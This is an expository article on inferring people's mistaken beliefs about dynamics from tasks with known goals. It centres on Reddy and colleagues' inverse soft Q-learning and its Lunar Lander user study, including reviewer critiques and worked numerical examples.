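# Estimating what a person believes about how their actions work, from tasks with known goals

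## Why a known goal helps to reveal a false belief

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's goals from their actions. The observer assumes some link between what the person wants and what they do, then searches for the goal that best explains their actions. Economists call the same problem dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. Most methods in both fields assume that the person knows how the world will respond to their actions. People are often wrong about that, and an observer who relies on the assumption will then attribute to the person's goals what was caused by a false belief. One remedy is to watch the person first on tasks whose goal the observer already knows, and to measure the error in their beliefs there.

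A player who keeps crashing a simulated lunar lander may want a soft landing but underestimate how fast the craft falls, and so brake too late. Or the player may judge the fall correctly and not mind crashing. Both explanations predict the same late braking, so recordings of it can't show which is right. The difference matters to anyone writing software to help the player, because the program should brake earlier than the player does in the first case and not intervene in the second. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, had people play this game and found that they flew as though they underestimated gravity.

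### How goals and beliefs produce actions

A state, s, describes the situation at one moment. For the lander, it consists of the lander's position, speed and tilt, and the place where it should land. An action, a, is a command such as firing a thruster. The reward function, R(s, a, s′), gives a number for how good it is for the person that action a in state s led to state s′. The real dynamics are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. The person acts as if these probabilities were the ones in their internal dynamics model, T(s′ | s, a), which may differ from the real dynamics and from what the person would say if asked. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the person takes each action in each state. The policy is the only one of these that an observer can read directly from behaviour.

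To get from a reward function and a set of beliefs to a policy, the observer needs a rule of choice. The usual one makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its soft Q-value:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The soft Q-value Q(s, a) is the value of an action, counting later rewards, for someone who chooses better actions more often but not always. The number β is the person's choice consistency, and a low β means noisy choices. If two actions have values 2 and 1, a person picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time when β = 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time when β = 5. Reddy and colleagues leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. The size of the rewards then determines how consistent the choices are, because doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β.

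The soft Q-values themselves come from the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

In words, an action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the value of the state it leads to, averaged over the next states that the person expects. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V is the soft value of a state:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a))

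Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this formula a "soft" maximum. Its result is slightly higher than the value of the best available action. For the actions worth 2 and 1, with β = 1, it is about 2.31. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that when β = 1, the excess is at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The note also proves that exactly one set of soft Q-values satisfies the equations for a given reward function and given dynamics. The observer's choice of R, T and β therefore determines the policy.

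Researchers disagree somewhat about what the randomness represents, though the formula is the same under each interpretation. Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume the person always picks the best action, but that temporary preferences the observer cannot see affect which action is best. This also explains why the soft value is higher than the value of the best action, since a person who can follow a temporary preference does slightly better on average. Machine-learning researchers tend to model the randomness as a direct preference for varied behaviour or treat it as error.

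The formula cannot account for a mistake that always goes the same way. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes random noise around good choices cannot tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. In the equations above, a false belief about the effects of actions can enter only through T in the soft Bellman equation. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods set T to the real dynamics and solve for R.

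### Why actions alone cannot settle the matter

A small invented case shows the difficulty in numbers. The lander's pilot has one decision left: burn the engine now, which brings the craft down slowly and safely, or coast, which ends either in a quick landing or in a crash. Let the slow landing be worth 0 and the quick one 2, and let β be 1. The pilot coasts on 73 per cent of occasions, so by the choice rule coasting must be worth about 1 more to them than burning. Write p for the probability of a crash that the pilot believes in, and c for what a crash is worth to them. Then

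2(1 − p) + pc = 1

which is one equation in two unknowns. A pilot who thinks the chance of a crash is 0.1 and values a crash at −8 satisfies it. If the real chance is 0.8, so does a pilot who knows this and values a crash at 0.75, and who would therefore sooner crash than land slowly. Watching either of them for another thousand rounds would only pin down the 73 per cent more closely.

Real problems have far more unknowns than this. Rawat and Rust count the free parameters in a problem with |S| states and |A| actions. A policy has |S|(|A| − 1) of them, while the reward function, the beliefs and the discount factor together have 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|. On a grid of 49 squares with four possible moves, there are 147 numbers to use as evidence and 9,752 unknowns, nearly all of them beliefs.

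Both pilots choose sensibly given what they believe and want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption and asked what an observer can infer about someone whose rationality is unknown. They use the term "planner" for the procedure, including any biases, that turns a person's reward function and situation into a policy. They conclude that when the planner is unknown, behaviour puts no restriction on the reward function.

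Shah and colleagues restate the proof in one line. Let D be the person's true planner, w the world they act in and r* their true reward function, so that the observed policy is D(w, r*). For any other reward function r′, define a second planner D′ that ignores the reward it receives and always returns the observed policy. Then D′(w, r′) equals D(w, r*), so D′ and r′ together fit the evidence perfectly. The pilot might want to land, to crash or to burn as much fuel as possible, because a planner that ignores the goal would produce the same flying in each case. More data cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the complete policy.

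Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out a planner that ignores its reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function together. By that measure, an account in which a person acts as they do and wants nothing takes hardly more code than a description of the policy itself. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little code, so an account of a competent pilot who wants to land is about as simple as one of a pilot who wants to crash and gets it backwards every time. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the account a reasonable judge would accept is more complex than these. The whole argument depends on using a programming language that was not designed to favor a particular answer.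 Still, the case against relying on simplicity is strong. The observer has to add what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that cannot be learned from watching the person, however long the observer watches.

### Fixing the goal and solving for the belief

A known goal is one such assumption. Suppose the rules of the game set the value of a crash at −8, and the pilot accepts them. Then p is the only unknown in the equation above, and it must be 0.1. The observer can now conclude that the pilot badly underestimates the danger of coasting. Without the known goal, a pilot who liked crashing could have produced the same recording.

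Now the same pilot flies a cargo whose value the observer does not know, and coasts half the time, so coasting and burning must be worth the same to the pilot. If a quick landing is still worth 2 and the fitted belief is a crash probability of 0.1, then the value of a crash, c, satisfies 2(0.9) + 0.1c = 0. This gives c = −18, which means the pilot cares about this cargo a great deal. An observer who assumed that the pilot knew the real crash probability of 0.8 would instead solve 2(0.2) + 0.8c = 0, get c = −0.5, and conclude that the pilot hardly cares.

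Sometimes an activity already has a known goal. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis servers, who can reasonably be assumed to value winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form that beliefs can take, an observer can infer from a server's choices of direction how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. More often, the observer sets the task. A calibration task is any task whose goal or reward the observer knows and uses to learn something else about the person.

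Knowing the goal is not enough by itself, however. The planner that ignores its reward fits calibration tasks as well as any others, and a planner that merely lists what the person did on each calibration task fits all of them but implies nothing about the next task. Shah and colleagues therefore assume not only that some rewards are known, but also that the person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. Reddy and colleagues go further and fix the form of the planner, assuming that the person follows the soft choice rule and that only T may be wrong. Fixing the form narrows the possible explanations more than assuming similar planning does, because it limits the ways in which the person can be irrational. Even so, a single calibration task may be consistent with many possible beliefs, as the count for the grid suggests.

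Reddy and colleagues then proceed in two steps. In the first, they collect a person's actions on several calibration tasks. Each task i has its own known reward function Rᵢ and so its own soft Q-values Qᵢ, but all of them share one internal dynamics model. The fitting procedure looks for the T and the Qᵢ that make the recorded actions most probable,

maximise Σᵢ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ log πᵢ(a | s)

where the inner sum runs over the recorded state-action pairs of task i, on condition that every Qᵢ satisfies the soft Bellman equation for Rᵢ and T. The condition matters because without it the Q-values could take whatever shape matched the actions, and T would be idle. In practice the researchers replace the strict condition with a penalty that grows with the square of any violation. They note that the procedure could in principle run with unknown rewards as well, but that this usually made the right dynamics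 too hard to find.

The second step holds T fixed and applies it to tasks whose goal is unknown. One use is shared autonomy, in which a person gives a machine commands and software adjusts them. The software uses the command and the fitted T to work out which state the person was trying to reach, then picks the action that will really lead there. The other use is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with the fitted T in place of the real dynamics, to recover a reward function from actions that look misguided.

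Standard methods for fitting a model of dynamics cannot recover a person's beliefs, because they use records of what happened, not what the person expected. They take records of a state, an action and the state that followed, and train a model to predict the third from the first two. Suppose the pilot coasts at a height of 40 metres, expecting to be at 35 a second later, but the craft is in fact at 30. The log contains 40, "coast" and 30, but not 35. A model trained on a long enough log will recover the physics of the game, which Reddy and colleagues assume the observer already knows or can learn separately. The only evidence of the pilot's expectation is the choice to coast, and interpreting that choice requires knowing what the pilot was trying to do.

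Economists often fit the dynamics directly and treat the result as the person's beliefs, an assumption called rational expectations. This assumption solves the identification problem by ruling out false beliefs about how the person's actions work.

Other researchers divide the unknowns differently. Shah and colleagues used tasks with known goals to learn the person's whole planner, which allows for faults other than false beliefs about dynamics. They also tried using no known goals, assuming instead that the person is close to optimal. Reddy and colleagues tested an adaptation of a method by Herman and colleagues (2016), which estimates the reward function and the internal dynamics model together from the same actions.

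## The case for fitting the mistaken dynamics first

An action that looks poor in the real world may be close to the best one under the person's own model of the world. Reddy and colleagues build their method on this claim. For example, drivers skid on icy roads and tennis players hit the ball into the net with movements that would have worked if the road or the ball had behaved as they expected. A classic psychology study gives the claim some support. People's judgments about thrown objects were closer to the Aristotelian theory of impetus than to Newton's laws, because people ignore or underestimate inertia.

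If false beliefs of this kind cause a person's errors, it is useful to measure them first because they should carry over from one task to the next. A pilot who underestimates gravity will do so whichever pad they are heading for, so a belief that explains one set of landings should also explain the next. Planning biases, such as putting off unpleasant work, also push errors in a consistent direction, unlike random noise, but the observer must decide in advance which bias to look for.

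Reddy and colleagues suggest that someone may know the physics and still plan with a simpler version of it, because planning with the full version takes too much effort. The internal dynamics model would then describe the simpler version. The method requires the model to stay the same while the observer measures it. They consider this reasonable for someone who has practiced steering a robot from a distance and still finds it unintuitive.

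### Inverse soft Q-learning

Soft Q-learning computes good actions from rewards. Reddy and colleagues call their procedure inverse soft Q-learning because it works back from the actions and the rewards to the dynamics the person must have had in mind.

Each calibration task's soft Q-function, Qᵢ, is a table of numbers if there are few states and a small neural network if there are many. The tasks have separate Q-functions because the value of drifting left depends on which pad is the target. They share one T because how far the craft drifts is the same whichever pad is the target.

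A quantity called the soft Bellman error then ties the Q-functions to the shared model:

δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

It is the gap between the value that Qᵢ gives to an action and the value that the action ought to have if T were true. When the error is zero for every state and action, Qᵢ is exactly the soft Q-function of a person who believes T and wants Rᵢ. Reddy and colleagues penalize the square of this error, so the quantity they minimize is

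−Σᵢ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σᵢ Σₛ Σₐ δᵢ(s, a)²

The sum on the left runs over the recorded actions and is small when the Q-functions predict them well. The sum on the right runs over all states and actions, recorded or not, and the constant ρ sets how heavily Bellman errors are penalized. A standard optimization routine adjusts the Q-functions and T together.

T does not appear in the left-hand sum, so the recorded actions affect only the Q-functions. T changes only when a different T would bring the Q-functions closer to satisfying the Bellman equation.

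To see how sharing T works, suppose the pilot who can burn or coast flies two cargoes of known value. A crash is worth −8 with the cheap cargo and −18 with the precious one, while a quick landing is worth 2 and a slow one 0 with both. The pilot coasts 73 per cent of the time with each, so coasting must be worth 1 more than burning with both. That implies a believed crash probability of 0.1 with the cheap cargo and 0.05 with the precious one. But the model has only one crash probability for both cargoes, because the cargo does not change the physics.

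If the Bellman errors had to be exactly zero, and there were equally many choices with each cargo, the best single probability would be about 0.059. The fitted pilot would then coast 80 per cent of the time with the cheap cargo and 69 per cent with the precious one, both slightly wrong. Under a weak penalty, the Q-values can still match the pilot's 73 per cent coasting rate almost exactly, and the probability settles at about 0.06, where the squared errors are smallest, so the two methods nearly agree here. The value of coasting is then off by 0.4 with one cargo and by 0.2 with the other. Errors that stay large after fitting would suggest that no single belief explains what the pilot does.

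### Whether a penalty is good enough

The NeurIPS reviewers of Reddy and colleagues' paper criticized the penalty. One called it simple but "rather inefficient and unstable", and would have preferred to derive both the model of the person and the fitting criterion from a single optimization problem. Another objected to the word "constraint" because the method adds the squared error to the cost, and so trades two costs against each other. The reviewer thought it better to describe the method that way and drop the optimistic assumption that the errors can reach zero.

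Economists have faced the same choice for decades. Rawat and Rust describe three ways to impose the Bellman equation when fitting a model of a decision maker. The researcher can solve the equation again for every candidate set of beliefs and rewards, treat it as a strict constraint, or penalize violations. Solving it each time is the most exact, but each step of the usual fast method takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of states. This is practical for a grid of 49 squares, but not for a lander whose position and speed vary continuously.

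Estimation with a penalty can still use data efficiently. Luo and Sang (2022), in *Penalized Sieve Estimation of Structural Models*, propose estimators that impose the equilibrium conditions of an economic model as a penalty, and apply them to a game in which Walmart and Kmart decide whether to enter a market. They report that the estimators are consistent, meaning that they converge on the right answer as data accumulate, and asymptotically efficient, meaning that with enough data no comparable estimator is more precise. This result answers part of the reviewer's complaint, but it does not carry over directly to inverse soft Q-learning. Rawat and Rust explain that consistency requires the approximation of the Q-function to grow more flexible as the sample grows, whereas Reddy and colleagues used networks of a fixed size, with a single layer of 32 units. They also chose ρ by hand.

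Instability is harder to dismiss, because a small Bellman error does not guarantee accurate values. Errors can build up over later steps. Rawat and Rust bound the error in the values by the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a Bellman error of 0.1 allows values that are wrong by as much as 10. An error that adds the same amount to every value does no harm, because it leaves the choices unchanged. But an error that inflates the values of some states more than others could be a problem, because the fitting procedure might distort T to accommodate it.

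Reddy and colleagues make two further approximations for continuous states. They can't sum Bellman errors over infinitely many states, so they have a program take random actions in the real environment and apply the penalty only to the states and actions that come up. They also assume that the person expects exactly one outcome from each action, which reduces the average over next states to a single term.

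Reviewers of the paper by Reddy and colleagues criticized both shortcuts. One pointed out that the choice of random policy could matter a great deal and that the submission did not explain it. A random pilot probably crashes early and rarely reaches a slow final approach, so the penalty would hardly constrain the Q-functions where a competent pilot makes the most delicate decisions. Another reviewer noted that people seem to take uncertainty into account, and cited work on how they catch balls. A model where every action has one certain outcome cannot represent the pilot who thinks that coasting carries a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

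### The action intent prior

Even with these conditions in place, many internal dynamics models may explain the same actions equally well. Using several calibration tasks helps, since one task alone can be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to its target. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the beliefs that the fit can return, and they call this restriction the action intent prior. Write P for the real dynamics. The prior requires the internal dynamics model to have the form

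T(s′ | s, a) = Σₐ′ P(s′ | s, a′) f(a′ | s, a)

Here a is the command the person gives, a′ is the command they would have given had they known the real dynamics, and f(a′ | s, a) is the probability that someone who gives a in state s means a′. Suppose the button marked "left" really moves a marker down, and the button marked "up" moves it left. Someone who presses "left" to go left would have pressed "up" had they known this, so f assigns probability 1 to "up" when the command is "left".

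The observer now has to fit f instead of T, which means estimating far fewer values. On a grid of 49 squares with four commands, a full table for T has 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 entries, while a table for f has 49 × 4 × 4 = 784.

The drawback is that the prior allows the person to expect only outcomes that some action could really produce. The pilot who coasts at 40 metres expects to be at 35 a second later, but coasting really leads to 30. If burning leads to 36 and there are no other commands, no action leads to 35, so the prior cannot represent the pilot's belief. The closest it can come is a belief in 36 with probability five sixths and 30 with probability one sixth. This averages 35 but describes a pilot who is unsure what will happen, while the actual pilot is confident and wrong. In Reddy and colleagues' simulations, the prior improved accuracy when a user had mixed up the buttons in the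 same way everywhere, but its effect was uneven when the mix-up varied from square to square.

A reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper asked whether there was an easier way to get f. The observer could work out the best action in each state under the real dynamics, then count which command the user gives when each action is best. This ought to work for a user who has only swapped the buttons, because they believe that all four directions are available and plan the same route as anyone else. It would fail for a user who believes that two buttons both move up and none moves left. That user would plan routes that avoid moving left, so the best action under the real dynamics would be a poor guide to what they meant to do. Inverse soft Q-learning allows for this because it computes the plan under the believed dynamics.

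### Two uses for the fitted model

For shared autonomy, Reddy and colleagues turn the idea of taking the person where they meant to go into a formula. When the person gives command aʰ in state s, the rule for the software is to

choose the a that minimizes KL( T(· | s, aʰ) ‖ P(· | s, a) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. It is zero when the two are the same and grows as they differ more. The pilot at 40 metres presses "coast", expecting to reach 35 metres. Coasting would actually lead to 30 metres and burning to 36, so the software burns because that result is closer to what the pilot expected.

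When outcomes are certain, the divergence in the formula is zero if the two outcomes coincide and infinite if they differ, so 36 would count as no better than 30. Adding a little noise of equal size to both predictions fixes this, because the divergence is then proportional to the squared distance between the two outcomes.

This kind of help works one step at a time. If the software can always deliver the state that the person expected, the craft behaves as though the person's beliefs were true, and their plan succeeds for the reasons they thought it would. The software does not evaluate the plan, and it cannot exceed the engine's limits. A pilot who thinks gravity is weaker than it is may put off braking until no real action will slow the craft enough, and nothing in the rule would make the software brake earlier.

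The other use is reward inference, with T in place of the real dynamics. With the action intent prior, one can also replace each recorded command with the command the person meant. The corrected recordings can then go into any inverse reinforcement learning method, including those that don't take a dynamics model as input.

One of the reviewers of Reddy and colleagues thought this second use less relevant in practice than assistance, because it requires a person whose goal is unknown, who has seriously wrong beliefs, and who is still willing to give demonstrations on several other tasks. That description is fair, but the extra demonstrations are less of a burden when someone will operate the same machine for months, since the observer needs to calibrate only once as long as the person's beliefs do not change.

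### Tests on simulated users

A simulated user has known beliefs, which no human does, so simulation allows a direct check of whether the method finds them. Reddy and colleagues took the idea for one test from the finding that people neglect inertia. A simulated user has to move a small mass across a square to a target as quickly as possible, using four arrow keys. Along each axis, the position x and the velocity v change according to

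x′ = x + k₁v + k₂u

v′ = k₃v + k₄u

where u is 0.01 or −0.01 when the user presses a key for that axis. In the real environment k₂ is 0 and the other three numbers are 1. A key press therefore changes the velocity, and the velocity persists. The user acts as though keys moved the mass directly and it stopped by itself.

If the mass starts at rest, ten presses of the same key move it 45 per cent of the square's width and leave it moving at a tenth of the width per step. The user expects those presses to move it only a tenth of the width and leave it at rest. Users with this belief send the mass back and forth past the target or out of the square.

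Reddy and colleagues collected 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 calibration tasks and fitted k₁ through k₄ separately for each axis, eight parameters in all. They sampled the states for the penalty from 500 runs of a random policy. The fit gave k₃ = 0, which corresponds to believing that there is no inertia, and k₂ = 1 with k₄ = 0, which corresponds to believing that the keys change position directly. It also gave k₁ = 1, the value in the real environment, which was consistent with the user's behavior. With the fitted model, the assistance rule took the user more or less straight to the target.

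So the approximations for continuous states did not prevent the procedure from finding the right answer, and the fit was stable when Reddy and colleagues repeated it with different random seeds. But the test was easy in some respects. The form of the equations was right from the start, which left only eight numbers to find. The researchers also limited each number to the range from 0 to 1, and every correct value lay at one end of that range, so an estimate that overshot was pushed back to the correct value. A belief that inertia is half as strong as it really is would have been a harder test. They acknowledge that their models of continuous tasks have few parameters and that larger models would need better ways of ruling out wrong solutions.

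Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on a seven-by-seven grid, where each of four commands moved the user one square. The reward was large for reaching the target, strongly negative for leaving the grid, and slightly positive for getting closer to the target. They scrambled the user's beliefs about which command moved in which direction, in the same way on every square, and had the user act near-optimally under those beliefs.

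An observer who assumes that this user knows what the buttons do will badly misjudge what the user wants. Suppose the target is on the left, and the user keeps pressing a button that they think moves left but that moves down. In the recording, the user moves to the bottom edge and keeps trying to go further. If they knew what the button did, the best explanation would be that they liked the bottom of the grid, or even liked leaving it.

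Reddy and colleagues compared three ways of inferring the reward function. For each, they optimized a new policy for the inferred reward function and measured how much true reward it collected, over ten tasks with ten random seeds each. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the user's beliefs are correct, failed to learn the rewards. A method that estimated the rewards and the internal dynamics together did better than a random policy but much worse than fitting the dynamics first. When the standard algorithm used the fitted dynamics, it inferred accurate rewards.

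The comparison with joint estimation matters most here. A reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper objected that beating standard inverse reinforcement learning proved little, because the experiment deliberately broke that method's central assumption, and asked for a comparison with a method that learns both unknowns at once. The published result provides that comparison and is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behavior alone cannot separate a person's goals from their faults. But calibration supplies information that joint estimation lacks: what the user was trying to do on the calibration tasks. The gap between the two results at least partly reflects how much that information helps, so it doesn't show that inverse soft Q-learning is the better algorithm in general.

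All of these users were programs that the researchers built to satisfy the method's assumptions. They pursued the given goal, planned well under their own beliefs and never changed those beliefs. A reviewer found the fixed beliefs odd. Someone who moves through the grid and watches what happens should soon notice that "left" goes down, and the method cannot handle a belief that changes. The simulations show that the procedure can find a false belief when there is one, but they don't show whether people resemble these users. Reddy and colleagues later tested twelve people on the Lunar Lander game.

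### Good planning with a bad model

Another reviewer questioned the method's central assumption that a person may be completely wrong about the world and still plan almost perfectly given those beliefs. The reviewer accepted that restricting the fitted model reduces how wrong it can be, but wanted a more principled way to combine false beliefs with poor planning, and a clearer statement of the method's limits.

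The worry is that the method attributes every systematic error to T, the fitted beliefs. A pilot with slow reactions brakes late, and so does a pilot who underestimates gravity. The soft choice rule treats scattered mistakes as noise, but it can't explain consistently late braking that way, so the fit changes T instead. This may not matter if T is only meant to describe how the person acts, because a slow pilot who flies as if gravity were weak may benefit from the same help as one who believes it is. That argument is reasonable for tasks much like those used for calibration. It is weaker for other tasks, because slow reactions matter a great deal in a fast descent and very little in a slow one, while a false belief about gravity matters in both.

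No fitted model will be exactly right, and its errors can distort the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how large this distortion is for models of human behavior in general, with false internal dynamics as one case. They measure a model's error by the KL divergence between the person's true policy and the policy the observer assumes.

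Hong and colleagues first prove that, when actions are continuous, there can always be a person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one but whose recorded actions lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward function. The proof constructs this person by altering the policy at exactly the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues consider that contrived, and it is hard to think of a human error that would depend so closely on which actions were recorded.

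Under a further assumption they obtain a much more useful bound. Let θ be the numbers that define the reward function. The assumption, called strong log-concavity, is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average is over the states that the person actually visits, and c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to θ. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the divergence halves the bound. By this argument, a model of a person's false beliefs is useful even when it is only approximately right.

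In the example of the pilot's unknown cargo, the fitted crash probability of 0.1 put the value of a crash at −18, while assuming that the pilot knew the real probability gave −0.5. If calibration had given 0.12 instead of 0.1, the observer would solve 2(0.88) + 0.12c = 0 for the value of a crash, c, and get −14.7. At the true reward, the KL divergence between the pilot's policy and the assumed one is about 0.02 with a fitted probability of 0.12 and 6.3 without calibration.

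Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on grid worlds and Lunar Lander, using both simulated biases and data from people, and found that small errors in the model of the person did not produce large errors in the inferred reward. Their bound assumes that the data would determine the reward function if the model of the person were correct. It also relies on log-concavity, which they show can fail in a simple navigation problem.

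## What twelve Lunar Lander players showed

Reddy and colleagues recruited nine men and three women, with an average age of 24, to play Lunar Lander. The player has to land between two flags without crashing or flying out of bounds, using a main engine and two side thrusters. The player can steer left, steer right or do neither, each with the main engine on or off, which makes six possible commands.

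The flags could mark any of nine landing sites, and each site counted as a separate task. Participants learned the rules and practiced for 9 to 18 episodes, each a single landing attempt. They then played 45 episodes without help and 45 with it, in an order balanced across participants so that practice would not favor either condition. The 45 unassisted episodes, five per site, also served as the calibration data.

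### Fitting the players' physics

The researchers assumed a reward function with a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds, and penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the landing site. The players probably shared the main goal, since even without help they gave an average of 6.42 out of 7 when asked whether they understood how to complete the task.

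The penalties for speed and tilt are less certain, because the rules of the game don't determine how much a player should mind coming in fast. A player who minds less than the researchers assumed will brake later than the reward function recommends. The late braking is then fitted as a belief that the craft falls slowly, which is close to what the study found. A reviewer for NIPS 2018 (now NeurIPS) thought rewards were easy to specify for games and asked how anyone would get a person to optimize a given reward in a real application. But even in a game like Lunar Lander, only part of the reward seems easy to specify.

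Seven parameters govern the game's physics, including engine power and game speed. Game speed is the amount of time by which the simulation advances at each step. The researchers could run the game at any setting, but they had no formula linking the settings to the outcomes, so they could not adjust the parameters directly, as they had in the simulation of the moving mass. They drew 100 random settings instead and fitted a weight φⱼ to each, with the weights adding up to 1. The Bellman error became

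δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σⱼ φⱼ [Rᵢ(s, a, sⱼ′) + γVᵢ(sⱼ′)]

where sⱼ′ is the state that action a leads to under setting j. A setting gains weight if the player's actions would have been sensible in a game with that physics. A hundred settings cover seven parameters very thinly, since an even grid of that size would have fewer than two values for each parameter.

Game speed mattered much more than the other six parameters, for both the fit and how much the software could help. Reddy and colleagues then searched over game speed alone, keeping the others at their defaults. The best fit was a game that ran more slowly than the real one, with weaker forces and slower motion.

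The researchers connect this result to their impression, from recordings of the play, that people flew as though they underestimated gravity. The two are compatible, but slowing the game changes more than gravity. Because only game speed could vary in the second search, the fit could not show whether people misjudged gravity or engine power in particular. The researchers also chose that parameter after seeing the results of the first search, so the second search describes the same pattern more closely but is not an independent test of it.

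The fitted game explained the players' actions better than the real game did. Overfitting is a minor worry, because the researchers estimated one number from 45 landings per player. A bigger worry is that every candidate explanation was a version of the game. The researchers did not include one in which the player knows the real physics but reacts late.

### Flying with help

Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often when the software steered the craft towards where each command would have taken it in the slower game. Reddy and colleagues tested the differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each player with themselves. It gave F(1,11) = 109.58 for the success rate and F(1,11) = 126.33 for the crash rate, with p < 0.0001 for both. The average gain was about three times the standard deviation of the gains across players. With twelve players,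 F values this large are possible only if all of them crashed less often with help and at least eleven landed successfully more often, so the effect is not in doubt despite the small sample.

With assistance, the craft also flew 30 per cent slower on average and was less likely to tip over. Unassisted players performed 18 actions a minute, while assisted players performed 84. The researchers consider this one of the main advantages of the assistance, because switching quickly between thrusters keeps the craft stable. They describe the 84 actions as the players' own, but the software determined what the thrusters did, so some of the switching may have come from the software.

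Players also rated their agreement with ten statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement. These are the averages for five of them:

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
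| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". That statement was true without help, when the game obeyed every key press, and often false with help, when the software could substitute another action. Players still rated it slightly higher with help. They seem to have judged control by whether the craft went where they wanted, which the software was built to achieve.

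Players' ratings of how well they understood the physics are the closest measure of their beliefs. The average rose from 4.58 to 6.00, as one would expect if the software had made the craft behave the way players already thought it should. But a slower craft is easier for anyone to follow, and that alone could have raised the rating. The low rating for improvement without help fits the method's assumption that beliefs stay the same during calibration. Even with help, players on average disagreed that they had avoided crashing, so many crashes remained.

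### False beliefs or slow reactions

Reddy and colleagues did not know the players' true beliefs, so they could not check the fitted model against them. They argue instead that the model helped people land, which gives some confidence that it is accurate. This argument works only if an inaccurate model would have helped less, which there is good reason to doubt here.

Suppose a player knows the physics perfectly but reacts 0.3 seconds late. The craft is falling at 10 metres a second and needs 10 metres to stop. The player means to brake at a height of 10 metres, but starts at 7 and crashes. At 7 metres a second, the same engine would stop the craft in 4.9 metres, and the craft would fall only 2.1 metres during the delay. Software that slows the craft would therefore help this player a great deal, even though the player has no false belief to correct. Fitting the player's beliefs to these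 actions would probably still produce a false belief that explains the late braking.

A NIPS reviewer raised a similar possibility about the simulated grid users, asking whether someone who had learned how the buttons were scrambled might make mistakes only because they couldn't pick the right one quickly enough. This concern is stronger for the lander, where the action is fast and the players are human.

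Slow reactions are enough to cause crashes in this game. Reddy's doctoral dissertation, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), describes a simulated pilot that learned to fly by practicing in the real game and so had no built-in false belief about the game's physics. Reddy then made the pilot repeat its previous action with probability 0.85 at every step. The game runs at 50 steps a second, so the pilot made a new decision about every 0.13 seconds on average. It landed successfully in 15 per cent of episodes and crashed in 75 per cent. The optimal simulated pilot, without this handicap, succeeded in 72 per cent and crashed in 3 per cent.

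Help can also work without any model of what the player believes. In another experiment in the dissertation, twelve people played a more forgiving version of Lunar Lander, in which the craft had sturdier legs. A software copilot had learned by trial and error how valuable each action was. It ruled out poor actions and carried out the remaining one closest to the player's command. Success rates rose and crash rates fell, with F(1,11) = 165.00 and 260.00, and the players and copilot together switched between actions faster than players did alone. Comparing these figures with the earlier ones is unwise because the game was altered. The copilot also had information that the belief-based software lacked, since its training rewarded successful landings and penalized speed and tilt. Still, useful help of either kind seems to produce a large improvement and faster switching in this game, so neither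 result is much evidence about beliefs.

The original study would have been more informative with a third condition, in which the software slowed the craft by more or less than the fitted amount for some episodes. If players had done best at the fitted amount, the result would have supported that specific number, rather than only showing that a slower game is easier. It still would not have shown whether players believed the game was slow or needed it to be slow. Reddy has published the fitting code and the modified game, so other researchers have a starting point for such a test.

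### Everyone's model was the same

Some participants played with help first, before they had produced any unassisted play to learn from, so Reddy and colleagues gave each participant a model fitted to the pooled, unassisted play of everyone before them. After each participant had finished both conditions, the researchers fitted a second model to that person's play alone, and it was the same as the first every time.

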